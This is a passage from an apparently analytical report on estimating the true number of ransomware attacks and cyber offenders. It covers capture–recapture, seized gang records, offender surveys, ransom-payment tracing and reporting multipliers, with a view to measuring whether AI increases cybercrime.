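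Small victims also differ more from one another. Meurs and colleagues mention Deadbolt, a type of ransomware that mainly hits individuals and small businesses. Only 2.8% to 5.1% of its victims went to the police. If criminals use AI mainly to attack many more small companies, most of the additional attacks will fall in the group that this method measures worst.

### How much the answer depends on the model

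The intervals also understate the uncertainty in the estimates for larger companies. The paper's 95% interval for the total number of attacks on large companies is 55 to 123, and its lower end is below the 57 attacks already known. More importantly, the interval doesn't account for the possibility that the chosen model is wrong.

Adding a direct link between the police and the leak sites raises the estimated total for large companies from 81 to 169, and the number on no list from 24 to 112. The total rises from 131 to 274 for medium companies and from 2,373 to 11,978 for small ones.

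The two standard measures for choosing a model give different answers on whether to include this link. Both reward a close fit to the data and penalise each extra term. The penalty per term is 2 points under the Akaike information criterion (AIC). Under the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), it is the logarithm of the number of observations, which is about 6 here. The extra link improves the fit by 3.8 points, which is enough for the AIC but not for the BIC. Meurs and colleagues follow the BIC and leave the link out.

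They defend this choice with a further test. When they exclude small companies and keep the extra link, they get 81 and 130 again, so they attribute the higher totals to the small companies. That explanation is reasonable, since the model applies the same link to all three company sizes and the small companies' lists behave differently. But with small companies excluded, only five attacks were on both the response firm's list and a leak site, and the police knew of four of them. If the police had known of the fifth, the estimate would have been infinite. The agreement is weak support for the lower totals because it depends on a single attack.

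### The comparison with the Dutch survey

The researchers also check their results against the Cybersecurity Monitor of Statistics Netherlands (CBS), which surveys about 20,000 companies and 22,000 self-employed people. The paper compares the survey's yearly rates with intervals covering four years, so the results do not agree closely with the survey, although the researchers conclude that they do.

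CBS's *Cybersecuritymonitor 2022* reports that 4.0% of companies with 250 or more employees had a ransomware attack in 2021, and its *Cybersecuritymonitor 2023* (2024) gives a rate of 2.3% for 2022. The paper compares these annual rates with its own interval of 2.1% to 4.7%, which is 55 to 123 attacks divided by about 2,600 large companies. But those attacks span four years, so the annual range is 0.5% to 1.2%. Even the published, double-counted totals would give only 1.1% to 1.7% a year. For medium companies, the survey's 2.3% for 2021 is above even the four-year interval of 1.0% to 1.9%, though the paper says it falls within that interval.

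The gap is easier to see in numbers of companies:

| | Survey, 2021 and 2022 | Capture–recapture, 2019–2022 | Survey's yearly rate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 160 | 81 | 4.0 |
| Medium | 370 | 131 | 5.6 |

The survey's estimate may be too high. Meurs and colleagues suggest that it includes attempted attacks and companies that suffered only because a supplier was attacked. False answers could also explain much of the gap. If 0.8% of large companies had an attack and 2% of the others wrongly said they had, the survey would find 2.8%. If the survey is right, nearly 80 large companies turned to the police in 2021 and 2022, but the police data contain only 48 attacks on large companies in four years. Some of the difference may be companies that called the police but never filed a report, as many smaller victims did in the Dutch study of freelancers and firms.

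The capture–recapture estimate may also be too low. If companies that keep quiet avoid the police, the response firm and the press alike, the lists overlap more than they would if they were independent, and the method undercounts the victims on no list. The true rate could lie between the two estimates, but the data are not enough to determine where.

The survey's own figures are also provisional. In an April 2025 correction to *Cybersecuritymonitor 2023* (2024), CBS said that the ransomware figures could be improved and removed the table with the number of attacks. The revised edition still shows the percentages in a chart. The paper's 2021 survey rate of 2.0% for small companies also appears to be the sum of the rates for three separate groups (0.3%, 0.5% and 1.2%), which is not the rate for all of them together.

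### The dispute over sparse lists

Researchers who estimate the scale of modern slavery have argued for years about lists that barely overlap. In 2014 Bernard Silverman, then chief scientific adviser to Britain's Home Office, used lists from the police, charities, local councils and others to estimate that the UK had 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims in 2013. The lists contained 2,744 people, and fewer than one in ten were on more than one list.

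Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2021) argued that the method is unreliable for this purpose because such lists break its assumptions and overlap too little to support an estimate. Agencies refer victims to one another, which increases the overlap, but a victim in the care of one agency may have no reason to contact another, which reduces it. With so few overlaps, the data can't show which effect is stronger, and models that fit about equally well can give very different totals. The Dutch ransomware estimates have the same weakness.

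In *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* (2021), Lax Chan, Silverman and Kyle Vincent argued that statisticians can handle the problems caused by empty overlaps. They gave a way to check in advance whether a model has a finite and unique answer for a given table. They also proposed calculating intervals by repeating the choice of model on resampled data, so that uncertainty about the model widens the interval. The interval in the ransomware paper appears to assume one fixed model and would probably be much wider if calculated this way. Their approach answers the criticism about precision better than the one about assumptions, because resampling the same lists cannot add victims who appear on none of them.

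In *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation for the Quantification of Modern Slavery* (2022), Olivier Binette and Rebecca Steorts proposed testing the method on a population of known size. An analyst treats one list as the whole population and checks whether the other lists can recover its size. The Dutch ransomware data allow a simple version of this test. The police list had 48 attacks on large companies. Of these, 10 were also on the response firm's list, 10 were on leak sites, and 2 were on both, so the formula gives an estimate of 10 × 10 / 2 = 50.

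| | Attacks known to the police | Estimate from the other two lists |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 48 | 50 |
| Medium | 75 | 105 |
| Small | 303 | 11 |

The estimate for large companies is close to the known number, but only two attacks appear on all three lists, so the match could easily be luck. If three attacks did, the estimate would be 33. For small companies, the method misses 96% of a population whose size is known, which is stronger evidence against the small-company estimate than its wide interval. However, the test covers only victims who went to the police, and the link between appearing on the response firm's list and appearing on a leak site could differ among victims who did not.

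### Estimates from a single list

When there is only one list, an analyst can use the names that appear on it more than once. If many companies appear once and hardly any appear twice, there are probably many more that happen not to appear at all. Let n be the number of companies on the list, f₁ the number that appear once, and f₂ the number that appear twice. The statisticians Anne Chao and Daniel Zelterman each proposed an estimate in the 1980s:

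Chao: n + f₁² / (2f₂)

Zelterman: n / (1 − e^(−2f₂/f₁))

Suppose a police force has records of 100 companies with one ransomware report, 20 with two and 5 with three. Chao's formula estimates 125 + 10,000 / 40 = 375 victim companies in total, and Zelterman's estimates 379. Chao's estimate is a lower bound when companies differ in how likely they are to appear in the records. Zelterman's depends mostly on the companies with one or two reports, so a few with ten reports each have little effect.

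Both assume that a first report doesn't change the chance of a second. But a company often improves its security after a ransomware attack. If this prevented the second attack on 10 of the 20 companies that reported twice, those 10 would have one report each, and Chao's estimate would rise from 375 to 730 even though there were fewer attacks. A company that had a bad experience with the police may also not report a second attack, which would raise the estimate in the same way.

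The formulas also estimate how many companies could have appeared on the list, rather than the number of victims, so they include companies that escaped attack that year by luck. This makes sense for a group that is always present, such as active offenders, but is less useful for counting attacks on companies, since most companies have none in a given year.

### What a yearly estimate would need

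To measure growth in attacks, researchers would have to repeat the estimate every year, using the overlap between lists to distinguish changes in the share of attacks recorded from changes in the number of attacks. The Netherlands already has much of what this requires. In October 2023, the police, prosecutors, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and security companies signed an agreement called Melissa to share information on ransomware (NCC Group, *Melissa*, 2023). Each month they pool cases from about ten incident response firms and compare them with police reports.

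NCSC's *Jaarbeeld Ransomware 2024* (2025) and NCSC's *Jaarbeeld Ransomware 2025* give enough detail to apply the two-list formula:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Police reports | 101 | 65 |
| Response firms' cases | 45 | 40 |
| On both lists | 25 | 13 |
| Different attacks on record | 121 | 92 |
| Share of response clients who went to the police | 56% | 33% |
| Estimated total | 182 | 200 |

Recorded attacks fell by 24%, while the estimated total rose by 10%. A smaller share of the response firms' clients went to the police, so the drop in reports to the police may reflect less reporting rather than fewer attacks.

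The data are too sparse to show whether attacks rose. Allowing only for chance, the 95% intervals are roughly 140 to 220 for the first estimate and 120 to 260 for the second. Matching errors could matter as much. The companies share cases anonymously, and NCSC says this prevents it from fully checking for duplicates. If it had missed five matches in 2025, the true overlap would be 18 and the estimate 144, a fall of 21%.

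The centre does not use the overlap this way. To indicate how many attacks are missing, it borrows from an earlier version of the ransomware paper, saying that its sources capture about 40% of attacks on large and medium organisations and 10% to 15% of those on small ones. It infers that the true number of attacks on large and medium organisations is two to three times the number recorded. The 40% comes from the double count, and the corrected 67% to 71% would give a factor of 1.4 to 1.5. Even that factor may not apply to Melissa, which uses many response firms and no leak sites, because the paper used one response firm and the leak sites.

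A yearly series would first need a fixed scope. NL Digital Government, a Dutch government website, describes a drop from 147 incidents in 2023 to 121 in 2024. But the 2023 figure covered only organisations with more than 100 employees, according to Security Management's *Meerderheid ransomware-slachtoffers in 2023 geen back-up*, and the later figures seem to include smaller ones. The participating companies also change, and the consultancy PwC joined them for 2025. A new participant lengthens the response firms' list, which does no harm if its clients resemble those of the other firms, but distorts the trend if they are much more or less likely to go to the police.

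Participants would also need to match victims across lists without revealing their names. Each could use the same secret key to convert a company's registration number into a code, so a victim would have the same code on every list. The lists would also need to include the date of each attack and the size of the company. Size matters because a combined estimate is inaccurate when large companies are more likely to appear on every list.

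A third list would help check whether the police and response-firm lists are linked. Leak sites are the obvious candidate. *Ransomware-aanvallen op instellingen en bedrijven in Nederland* (Blom, Sahebali and colleagues, 2023) reviewed other Dutch sources for the justice ministry's research centre, including cyber insurers and IT service providers, according to an extract on ccinfo.nl. Insurers would add victims who told nobody else, but an insurer that sends its customers to a response firm would link its list to the firm's.

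The trend can be right even if the lists are linked, but only if the links stay the same from year to year. If the response firms had persuaded five more clients to go to the police in 2024, the police list would have grown to 106 and the overlap to 30, and the estimate would have fallen from 182 to 159 with no change in attacks. New reporting duties could easily have this effect.

Even with perfect matching and stable links, a country the size of the Netherlands has too few recorded attacks to reveal a modest uplift. If both years had overlaps like those of 2024, the total would have to rise by nearly 60% for an analyst to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Detecting a 20% rise would take about 160 attacks that appear on both lists each year, instead of 25. At the same rates of inclusion, that requires more than six times as many cases, so several countries would have to pool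 their data, using the same definitions. The Dutch survey's headline figures are too coarse to show a modest rise either, since Security Management's *Cybersecuritymonitor 2025* gives ransomware only as a rounded 1% of companies in 2024.

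## What can offenders' records, answers and payments reveal?

Ransomware groups keep records of their attacks because they have to match each victim with a decryption key and share out the ransom. When police seize these records, they can check how many of the victims had reported the attack. This gives a reporting rate without a survey or overlapping lists, but only for that group's victims.

### Seized records

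FBI agents had secret access to the control panel of the ransomware group Hive for seven months from July 2022. According to The Record's *We hacked the hackers*, Hive had attacked about 1,500 victims in more than 80 countries since June 2021. The FBI gave decryption keys to more than 300 victims who were under attack at the time and to more than 1,000 earlier victims. FBI Director Christopher Wray said that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported the attack to law enforcement.

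Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* calls the 20% an estimate, and neither article gives the numbers behind it. If Wray counted victims worldwide but only those reports made to US agencies, the true reporting rate was higher. Former officials told Axios that 20% was much higher than they had expected. One suggested that critical infrastructure operators had become better at calling the FBI after years of government outreach. Hive attacked many schools and hospitals, so victims of other groups may have reported less often.

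LockBit's seized records are harder to interpret. Police from several countries took over its systems in February 2024, and in June the FBI announced that it had more than 7,000 LockBit decryption keys (SC Media, *7K LockBit decryptors offered as FBI seeks trust, cooperation from victims*, 2024). A blog post, *Lockbit, a study in public health*, compares this figure with public victim counts, which range from 1,700 (US agencies, June 2023) to "over 3,000" (the security company Recorded Future). The post raises two possible explanations for the gap. The public counts may have included as little as a quarter of the incidents, or LockBit may have made several keys per victim.

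The records support the second explanation at least in part. The British National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* reports that LockBit's users, or affiliates, "built" more than 7,000 attacks between June 2022 and February 2024, but that at least 2,110 victims negotiated to some degree. Building an attack means generating a copy of the ransomware, and an affiliate can do that without using the copy, or do it twice for the same company. Of 194 affiliates, 148 built attacks and 119 negotiated with victims, which the agency treats as proof that they had attacked someone. One affiliate built 127 attacks and negotiated with 50 victims.

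The number of victims in those 20 months was therefore probably between 2,110 and 7,000, since some victims never reply to a ransom note. Even the lower figure suggests that the public counts were too low, because the US Justice Department's total of more than 2,500 victims covers over four and a half years.

These figures also affect the SaferAI baseline, which used LockBit's known victims to estimate that an affiliate had about three victims a year. The seized records give an average of at least 6.5 a year for the 194 affiliates, or 10.6 for the 119 who negotiated.

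Counting negotiation chats can overstate how many victims negotiated. In May 2025 someone hacked LockBit's rebuilt system and published its database. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) analyses this database, which covers a little over four months and contains 208 negotiation chats. In many of them the victim never wrote anything. People kept visiting some chats for long periods, and Castaño and colleagues suspect that these visitors were other researchers checking for news.

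For Deadbolt, which locked storage devices, the reporting rate of 2.8% to 5.1% comes from an undated study that Meurs and colleagues cite. According to NL Times' *Dutch police recover over 150 ransomware decryption keys* (2022), Deadbolt had locked 20,000 devices worldwide, at least 1,000 of them in the Netherlands. Dutch police paid the ransoms, received the keys and then cancelled the payments. The 150 or so keys covered every Dutch victim who had filed a complaint. If each victim had one device, at most about 15% of Dutch victims had filed one, which is compatible with the study's rate.

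| Victims | Share who told the police | Attacks implied by 100 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Large Dutch companies (corrected estimate) | 59% | 170 |
| Hive | about 20% | 500 |
| Deadbolt | 2.8–5.1% | 2,000–3,600 |

When reporting rates differ this much, a change in who gets attacked can hide a rise in attacks. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks like Hive's, 20% of which are reported, and 1,000 like Deadbolt's, 4% of which are reported. Police receive 240 reports. If attacks like Deadbolt's double, total attacks rise by 50%, but police receive 280 reports, only 17% more. AI could cause such a shift by making it cheaper to attack small victims like Deadbolt's.

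A trend in one group's records is also a poor guide to the trend in total attacks. The National Crime Agency says that LockBit's monthly attacks in the UK fell by 73% after the takedown, but affiliates who left may have joined another group.

### Surveys of offenders

Criminologists have long measured hidden crime by asking people what they have done. WODC (2024), the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, asks a random sample of people aged 10 to 23 in an online survey about offences they committed in the past 12 months. In 2023, 7% of those aged 12 to 18 said they had committed a cybercrime, but only 0.2% reported a serious one such as sending a virus. Across all types of crime, the share of young people who admitted an offence was ten times the share police had registered as suspects. WODC attributes this gap largely to offences too minor for the police to pursue.

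Survey results depend heavily on the wording of the questions. Lee and Holt (2020), in *Assessing the Factors Associated With the Detection of Juvenile Hacking Behaviors*, used answers collected from 51,059 pupils in classrooms in 30 countries between 2005 and 2007. Of these pupils, 7.3% said they had used a computer for "hacking", and a quarter of those said someone had found out the last time they did it. But the questionnaire did not define hacking, so some pupils may have counted guessing a sister's password, and the person who found out may have been a parent.

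For *Distinct group, distinct traits*, Bekkers, Moneva and Leukfeldt (2025) emailed 3,419 Dutch panel members aged 16 to 25 in August 2023, and 36% responded. The questionnaire asked whether they had ever hacked a system by technical means, flooded a site with traffic, defaced a website or spread malware, and how often in the past year. After the researchers discarded 17 people who had finished in under five minutes, 1,223 remained. About 37 of them (3.0%, or 3.7% after weighting for sex and education) reported at least one of these acts.

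Surveys of students in computing find far more offenders. In a survey of 892 Dutch ICT students described by VU Amsterdam, a narrow majority had recently committed a cyber offence, often a simple one. *Cyber Offending Among Young People*, based on 725 IT students, found that technical hacking, making or using hacking tools, and misusing access to someone's account had partly different risk factors, and recommends studying them separately. The distinction would also matter for measuring AI uplift, because a chatbot can help someone write a hacking tool but is little use to a student who already has a classmate's password.

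These surveys are unlikely to reach members of organised ransomware gangs. If all 194 LockBit affiliates lived in one country of 100 million adults, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 2% chance of including any of them, and an affiliate who was sampled would have strong reasons to lie. Many affiliates also live in countries where Western researchers don't run surveys.

Dutch police and prosecutors, however, warn of a rise in young Western criminals committing data theft, cryptocurrency theft and extortion, and say that AI makes their attacks faster and more convincing (Geuyen, 2026, *Politie en OM waarschuwen voor jonge westerse datadieven en ai-aanvallen*). If they are right, youth surveys cover a larger part of the problem than they used to.

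### Questions that hide the answer

People may deny a crime even in an anonymous survey. Indirect questioning tries to prevent this by making it impossible to tell from a person's answer whether they are an offender. *Two New Nonrandomized Response Models for Surveys on Sensitive Topics* describes this as the common feature of all such designs.

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the original version, randomised response, in 1965. Each respondent privately uses a spinner or a die to choose between two statements. With probability p it is "I have hacked into a computer", and with probability 1 − p it is "I have never hacked into a computer". The respondent answers yes or no without revealing which statement came up. If π is the true share of hackers, a hacker says yes with probability p and anyone else with probability 1 − p, so the expected share of yes answers is

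y = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (y − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

If p = 0.75 and 30% of respondents answer yes, the estimated share of hackers is π = (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 10%. Only a quarter of those who answer yes are hackers, so a yes doesn't show that a respondent is one.

The spinner adds noise, and the formula magnifies it. The 95% margin of error with n respondents is

1.96 × √[ y(1 − y) / n ] / (2p − 1)

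For 1,000 respondents and the numbers above, the error is 5.7 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. A larger p would reduce the error but make a yes more incriminating.

A list experiment avoids the spinner. Half the respondents, chosen at random, see four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and say *how many* are true of them, but not which. The other half see the same four plus "I have hacked into a computer". If the averages are 2.0 and 2.1, about 10% have hacked. The harmless statements need careful choice, because someone for whom all five are true has to admit to everything. They also add even more noise than the spinner. If the counts have a standard deviation of about 1, the methods need roughly these numbers of respondents:

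| True prevalence and margin of error | Direct question | Randomised response (p = 0.75) | List experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% ± 5 points | 140 | 1,300 | 6,100 |
| 1% ± 0.5 points | 1,500 | 117,000 | 615,000 |

The extra noise of randomised response is worth accepting if enough people lie and the crime is common enough. If half of all hackers deny hacking when asked directly and the true prevalence is 10%, a direct question gives an estimate of 5%. A larger sample would not reduce that five-point error, whereas randomised response with 1,000 people has a typical error of about three points. If the true prevalence is 1%, lying makes the direct estimate only half a point too low, but the randomised estimate is still typically off by nearly three points. For serious cybercrime, the direct question will usually be more accurate, even though some offenders lie.

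Indirect methods also require people to follow odd instructions. If 5% of the respondents in Warner's example distrust the spinner and say no whatever it shows, the estimate drops from 10% to 7%. If the true prevalence is 1%, the estimate drops below zero. Researchers have used randomised response to study fraud and doping, but experiments have not convincingly shown that it gets more honest answers than direct questions in online surveys. No published estimate of the number of hackers or ransomware criminals appears to use either randomised response or a list experiment.

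### Asking people whom they know

The network scale-up method asks respondents about their acquaintances, so each interview covers hundreds of people. Researchers first estimate how many people each respondent knows, usually by asking about groups of known size. If one adult in 100 is a nurse and a respondent knows four nurses, the respondent probably knows about 400 people. (In practice researchers use many such groups, because one gives a very rough answer.) The size of the hidden group is then

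(members of the group known to respondents / all people known to respondents) × population

Suppose 2,000 respondents each know 300 people, or 600,000 acquaintances in total, and they mention 60 hackers among those acquaintances. In a country of 17 million, that implies 60 / 600,000 × 17,000,000 = 1,700 hackers.

Criminals don't tell everyone they know about their crimes, which lowers the estimate. If only one in five of a hacker's acquaintances knows about the hacking, respondents will mention 12 hackers instead of 60, and the estimate will be 340. Hackers may also know fewer people than average, or mainly each other, which would lower the estimate further. Secrecy wouldn't distort the estimated trend if it stayed constant, but a wave of arrests could easily change how much hackers tell people.

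Counting victims through network scale-up looks more promising, because a firm that loses its systems for a week can hardly hide it from its suppliers. A survey could ask accountants or IT contractors, who each know many firms, how many had a ransomware attack in the past year. No published study appears to have used network scale-up to estimate the number of cybercriminals or of ransomware attacks on companies.

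### Ransom payments

Victims pay most ransoms in cryptocurrency, and every Bitcoin transfer stays on a public ledger. It is hard to tell which transfers are ransoms, but the way gangs divide the money often reveals them, because the shares are fixed. Hive's affiliates, for example, kept 80% of each ransom and its developers took 20%.

*Showing the Receipts* (2024) finds ransom payments through the negotiators who handle them for victims. Earlier researchers had studied 666 addresses from the Conti gang's internal chats, which leaked in February 2022, and found that one cluster had paid a large part of Conti's ransoms. They found more ransoms by looking for payments that came almost entirely from a low-risk exchange and that the recipient then split by an exact percentage. *Showing the Receipts* uses the same cluster to look for payments to every ransomware group. It concludes that the cluster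 is probably two related clusters, and that most payments from one are ransoms but only some from the other are. Analysts would overestimate total ransoms by counting every payment and underestimate them by counting only the certain ones.

For small ransoms, payments can reveal many more victims than police reports do. Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency analysis firm, traced over $2.3 million from about 5,000 Deadbolt victims in 2022, or about $460 each, according to Protos' *Dutch police recover 90% of victim decryption keys in ransomware scam*. Those victims correspond to a quarter of the 20,000 locked devices, at least five times the share of victims who went to the police.

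Payments miss everyone who refuses to pay, so they can fall while attacks rise. A gang's revenue is

attacks × share of victims who pay × average payment

If attacks rise 20%, from 1,000 to 1,200, while the share of victims who pay drops from 40% to 25% and the average payment stays at $500,000, revenue falls 25%, from $200 million to $150 million.

Chainalysis traced about $1.25 billion in ransoms for 2023 and $813 million for 2024, a fall of 35%. Some of the fall reflected a real drop in activity. Castaño and colleagues cite the firm's finding that LockBit's revenue fell by almost 80% after the takedown, close to the 73% fall in its UK attacks. But victims also had a new reason not to pay, because the seized systems showed that LockBit had kept stolen data after promising to delete it. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) argues that this exposed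 a critical flaw in the advice to pay. If more victims now refuse, revenue is a weaker indicator of the number of attacks than it was before 2024. Totals for recent years also tend to grow later, as analysts identify more of the gangs' addresses.

### Criminal forums and leaked chats

Criminals advertise on forums, and researchers can collect the posts without victims' help. Meurs and colleagues mention the market of initial access brokers, who break into companies and sell the access, as a possible source of data on ransomware. Counting the brokers' adverts would reveal some break-ins before the victims noticed them. But buyers may never use the access, sellers may advertise the same break-in twice or invent one, and established gangs may buy privately. A police raid on a big forum can also reduce the number of adverts without preventing any attacks.

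Forum posts also show when criminals began discussing AI, but criminals can discuss a tool without using it. If a widely publicised new chatbot doubles the number of posts about AI, the increase measures interest, and some of those posts will be from people trying to sell beginners a worthless "hacking AI".

Private chats are better evidence, because gang members have less reason to advertise to one another. The Conti chats date from before ChatGPT's release and the leaked LockBit database from more than two years after it, so researchers could compare how the two gangs worked. But with only two gangs, they could not separate the effect of AI from other differences between them. The LockBit database has 14 tables, including ones for negotiations and affiliates' logins, but none is for the tools that affiliates used to break in.

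### Which of these could measure AI's effect?

Payments are the most useful for a pre-AI baseline because the ledger that records them is permanent. Analysts can apply today's methods to ransoms from 2019 or 2021 and count the baseline and current periods in the same way. They can't do this with surveys if nobody ran one at the time. They would still have to estimate the share of victims who paid in each period. Hive's records can help estimate the number of pre-AI attacks from the number of police reports, since the group operated almost entirely before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Most of the LockBit records from 2022 to 2024 date from after that release.

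The offender surveys are much weaker as baselines. WODC changed its method in 2023, so its figures from that year can't be compared with those from 2005 to 2020. AI could not have affected the offending measured in the classroom survey of 2005 to 2007, but that survey is too old and too vague to indicate what teenagers would be doing now without AI.

However, surveys are the only one of these sources that let researchers ask offenders directly whether they used AI, for which step, and whether they could have managed without it. The first two answers would identify AI-assisted attacks. The third is a guess, and people who have just learned to hack with a chatbot may not know what they could have learned without one. Comparing offenders who use AI with those who don't would not solve this, because the most active offenders may also be the first to try new tools.

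A general youth survey also finds too few offenders to estimate how many use AI. If 30% of the 37 offenders in the Bekkers survey had used it, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 15 percentage points. ICT students are a better group to ask, because a narrow majority of the 892 surveyed, about 450, were offenders. That would reduce the margin to about four points, although the result would apply to computing students and not to the gangs that do most of the damage.

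## How can a count be corrected when the reporting rate is uncertain?

The simplest correction multiplies a recorded count by the inverse of the recorded share, a number that the UK Home Office calls a multiplier. Haslam, Acres and colleagues (2026), in *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020*, calculated multipliers for England and Wales by dividing survey-based estimates of all crimes by the official counts. The Home Office's *The economic and social costs of crime* had done the same for 2015/16:

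| Crime | Estimated total, 2019/20 | Recorded, 2019/20 | Multiplier | Multiplier in 2015/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a vehicle | 80,000 | 113,162 | 0.71 | 0.8 |
| Violence with injury | 885,974 | 540,808 | 1.64 | 2.6 |
| Robbery | 164,612 | 81,293 | 2.02 | 4.3 |
| Fraud | 3,675,000 | 312,040 | 11.78 | 53.6 |
| Cybercrime (hacking and viruses) | 876,000 | 26,215 | 33.42 | – |

A multiplier estimated for one type of crime can be badly wrong for another. The multiplier for fraud and cybercrime combined was 13.5, which would turn the 26,215 recorded cybercrimes into 353,000 instead of the 876,000 given by the multiplier for cybercrime alone.

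Multipliers also go out of date. Recorded robberies rose by 79% between the two years, while the estimated total fell by 15%. Applying the old multiplier to the new count would give 347,000 robberies, about twice the survey-based figure. The estimated number of frauds hardly changed, but the fraud multiplier fell because the earlier calculation counted only offences that the national fraud bureau had passed on to police forces, and the later one used a broader count.

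The multiplier for vehicle theft can fall below 1 because the police count includes company vehicles, which the household survey leaves out. Other multipliers may contain similar mismatches that are harder to see because the result is above 1.

The Home Office has no multiplier for cybercrime against businesses. Its commercial survey covers only some industries and interviews individual premises, so it would miss attacks that a head office handles. An older UK government paper on burglary worked around a similar gap by assuming that the ratio between the multipliers for homes and businesses stays the same over time. That would be a poor assumption for cyber attacks, because a law that makes companies report breaches doesn't affect reporting by households.

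### Separate multipliers for small and large firms

Reporting rates by company size allow a better correction. Meurs and colleagues quote such rates from the Dutch business survey for 2021 and 2022. Applying them to the police's ransomware cases from 2019 to 2022 gives:

| Company size | Police cases | Share of victims who told the police | Multiplier | Estimated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 303 | 24.9% | 4.0 | 1,217 |
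| Medium | 75 | 43.4% | 2.3 | 173 |
| Large | 48 | 48.4% | 2.1 | 99 |
| All | 426 | – | 3.5 | 1,489 |

The combined multiplier of 3.5 gives the right total here only because it comes from the same table. For large companies alone, it gives 168 attacks instead of 99. It also gives the wrong trend when the mix of targets changes. If attacks on large companies tripled to 297 and attacks on small ones fell by 198, the total would stay at 1,489. But the police would record about 473 cases, because large companies report more often, and the combined multiplier would show a rise of 11% where separate multipliers would show no change.

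The rates are doubtful. Meurs and colleagues also say that 18% of all companies with two or more employees told the police, but the average of the three groups can't be below their lowest rate, 24.9%. They may have averaged several groups of small companies without weighting them by size. At 18%, the 426 cases would imply 2,367 attacks.

Size is only one trait that affects reporting. *Using Victimization Reporting Rates to Estimate the Dark Figure of Domestic Violence* (2024) combines FBI incident records with a national victim survey to account for several traits. In this kind of correction, a record from a group that reports half its incidents counts as two, and a record from a group that reports 2% counts as 50. Records from the groups that report least therefore have the most influence on the total, but a group that never reports adds nothing.

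A count needs to be corrected for late reports before it is multiplied to account for unreported incidents. *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (2022) notes that some incidents take five to ten years to come to light. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) adjusts for such delays in eight US states and finds that breach frequency was stable before 2020 and rose afterwards, across states and levels of severity. Better detection everywhere could explain this rise, which is too widespread to be the result of a new law in one state.

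### Counts and losses

Losses need a different multiplier from counts, as the earlier calculation from FBI complaints showed. Published estimates vary widely depending on how they account for this difference. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) scales $16.6 billion of reported US losses up to at least $119 billion, about seven times as much. For Americans aged 60 and over, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, received reports of $2.4 billion in fraud losses in 2024. According to Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*, the agency puts the real figure between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, depending on the method, which is about 4 to 34 times the reported amount.

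The corrected total depends most on the reporting rate for the largest losses. The FTC attributes most of the growth in reported losses since 2020 to reports of more than $100,000. Suppose such reports make up $1.4 billion of the $2.4 billion in reported losses. If victims report 5% of all losses, the true total is $48 billion. If they report 5% of smaller losses but half of the largest ones, it is $1 billion / 0.05 + $1.4 billion / 0.5 = $22.8 billion.

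Cornwell and Watkins (2026), in *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024*, estimate losses from a survey that asks victims which band their loss fell into, such as £50 to £99. They don't scale up reported losses because they consider the reports too skewed to describe a typical fraud, since many involve no loss and a few involve millions. They multiply the estimated number of frauds in each band by the band's midpoint and get a total of £3.2 billion for individuals. The top band, £40,000 and over, has no midpoint, so they assume £60,000. This assumption keeps one extreme answer from dominating the total, but also limits how much the rarest and largest frauds can contribute.

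### Why more records don't help

An analyst might hope that a long enough series of counts would reveal the recorded share by itself. It can't. Suppose incidents follow a Poisson process, which means that they occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, and each has a probability q of entering the data. The number of records then also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean λq:

P(C records) = e^(−λq) (λq)^C / C!

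The formula depends only on the product λq. If λ is 1,000 attacks a year and q is 16%, the expected count is 160. It is also 160 if λ is 400 and q is 40%, and any given count has the same probability in both cases. Variation from year to year doesn't help separate λ from q, because the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean whatever share of incidents is recorded. Even a century of records would give only a very precise estimate of λq, not of λ itself.

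Treating the reporting rate q as completely unknown doesn't solve the problem. Bradshaw and Blei (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses*, cite a proof by Moreno and Girón that common "uninformative" assumptions give an infinite expected number of incidents, because very small reporting rates imply enormous totals. If 160 incidents were recorded and q is equally likely to be anywhere between 1% and 100%, the average estimate is about 740 incidents. Lowering the minimum q to 0.01% raises the average to about 1,470 with the same data.

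Dividing recorded counts by q doesn't recover the true series, even when q is known exactly. *Modelling Under-Reported Data* (2025) simulates counts in which each period's level depends on the previous one, keeps 40% of the cases and divides by 0.4. The corrected series has about the right average, but it is too noisy, and consecutive counts are less correlated than in the true series. With 1,000 attacks a year, chance alone typically moves the true number by about 32, but it moves the corrected number by about 79 if only 16% of attacks are recorded. A jump that would be clear in complete data can therefore be hard to distinguish from chance variation in the corrected series.

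### Bayesian models

A Bayesian model adds what the counts lack by starting from a prior, which is a probability distribution describing what is known about the reporting rate from other sources. Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, used one for tuberculosis in 557 regions of Brazil. Their model links an equation for the true number of cases to one for the share recorded. In simplified form:

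true cases ~ Poisson(λ), with log(λ) = α₀ + α₁x

recorded cases ~ Binomial(true cases, q), with log(q / (1 − q)) = β₀ + β₁w

Here x stands for anything that affects how many people fall ill, such as unemployment, and w for anything that affects how many cases the authorities find. The researchers used the share of patients who start treatment within a day as w, taking it as a sign of a well-run local programme. The logarithms keep λ above zero and q between 0 and 1.

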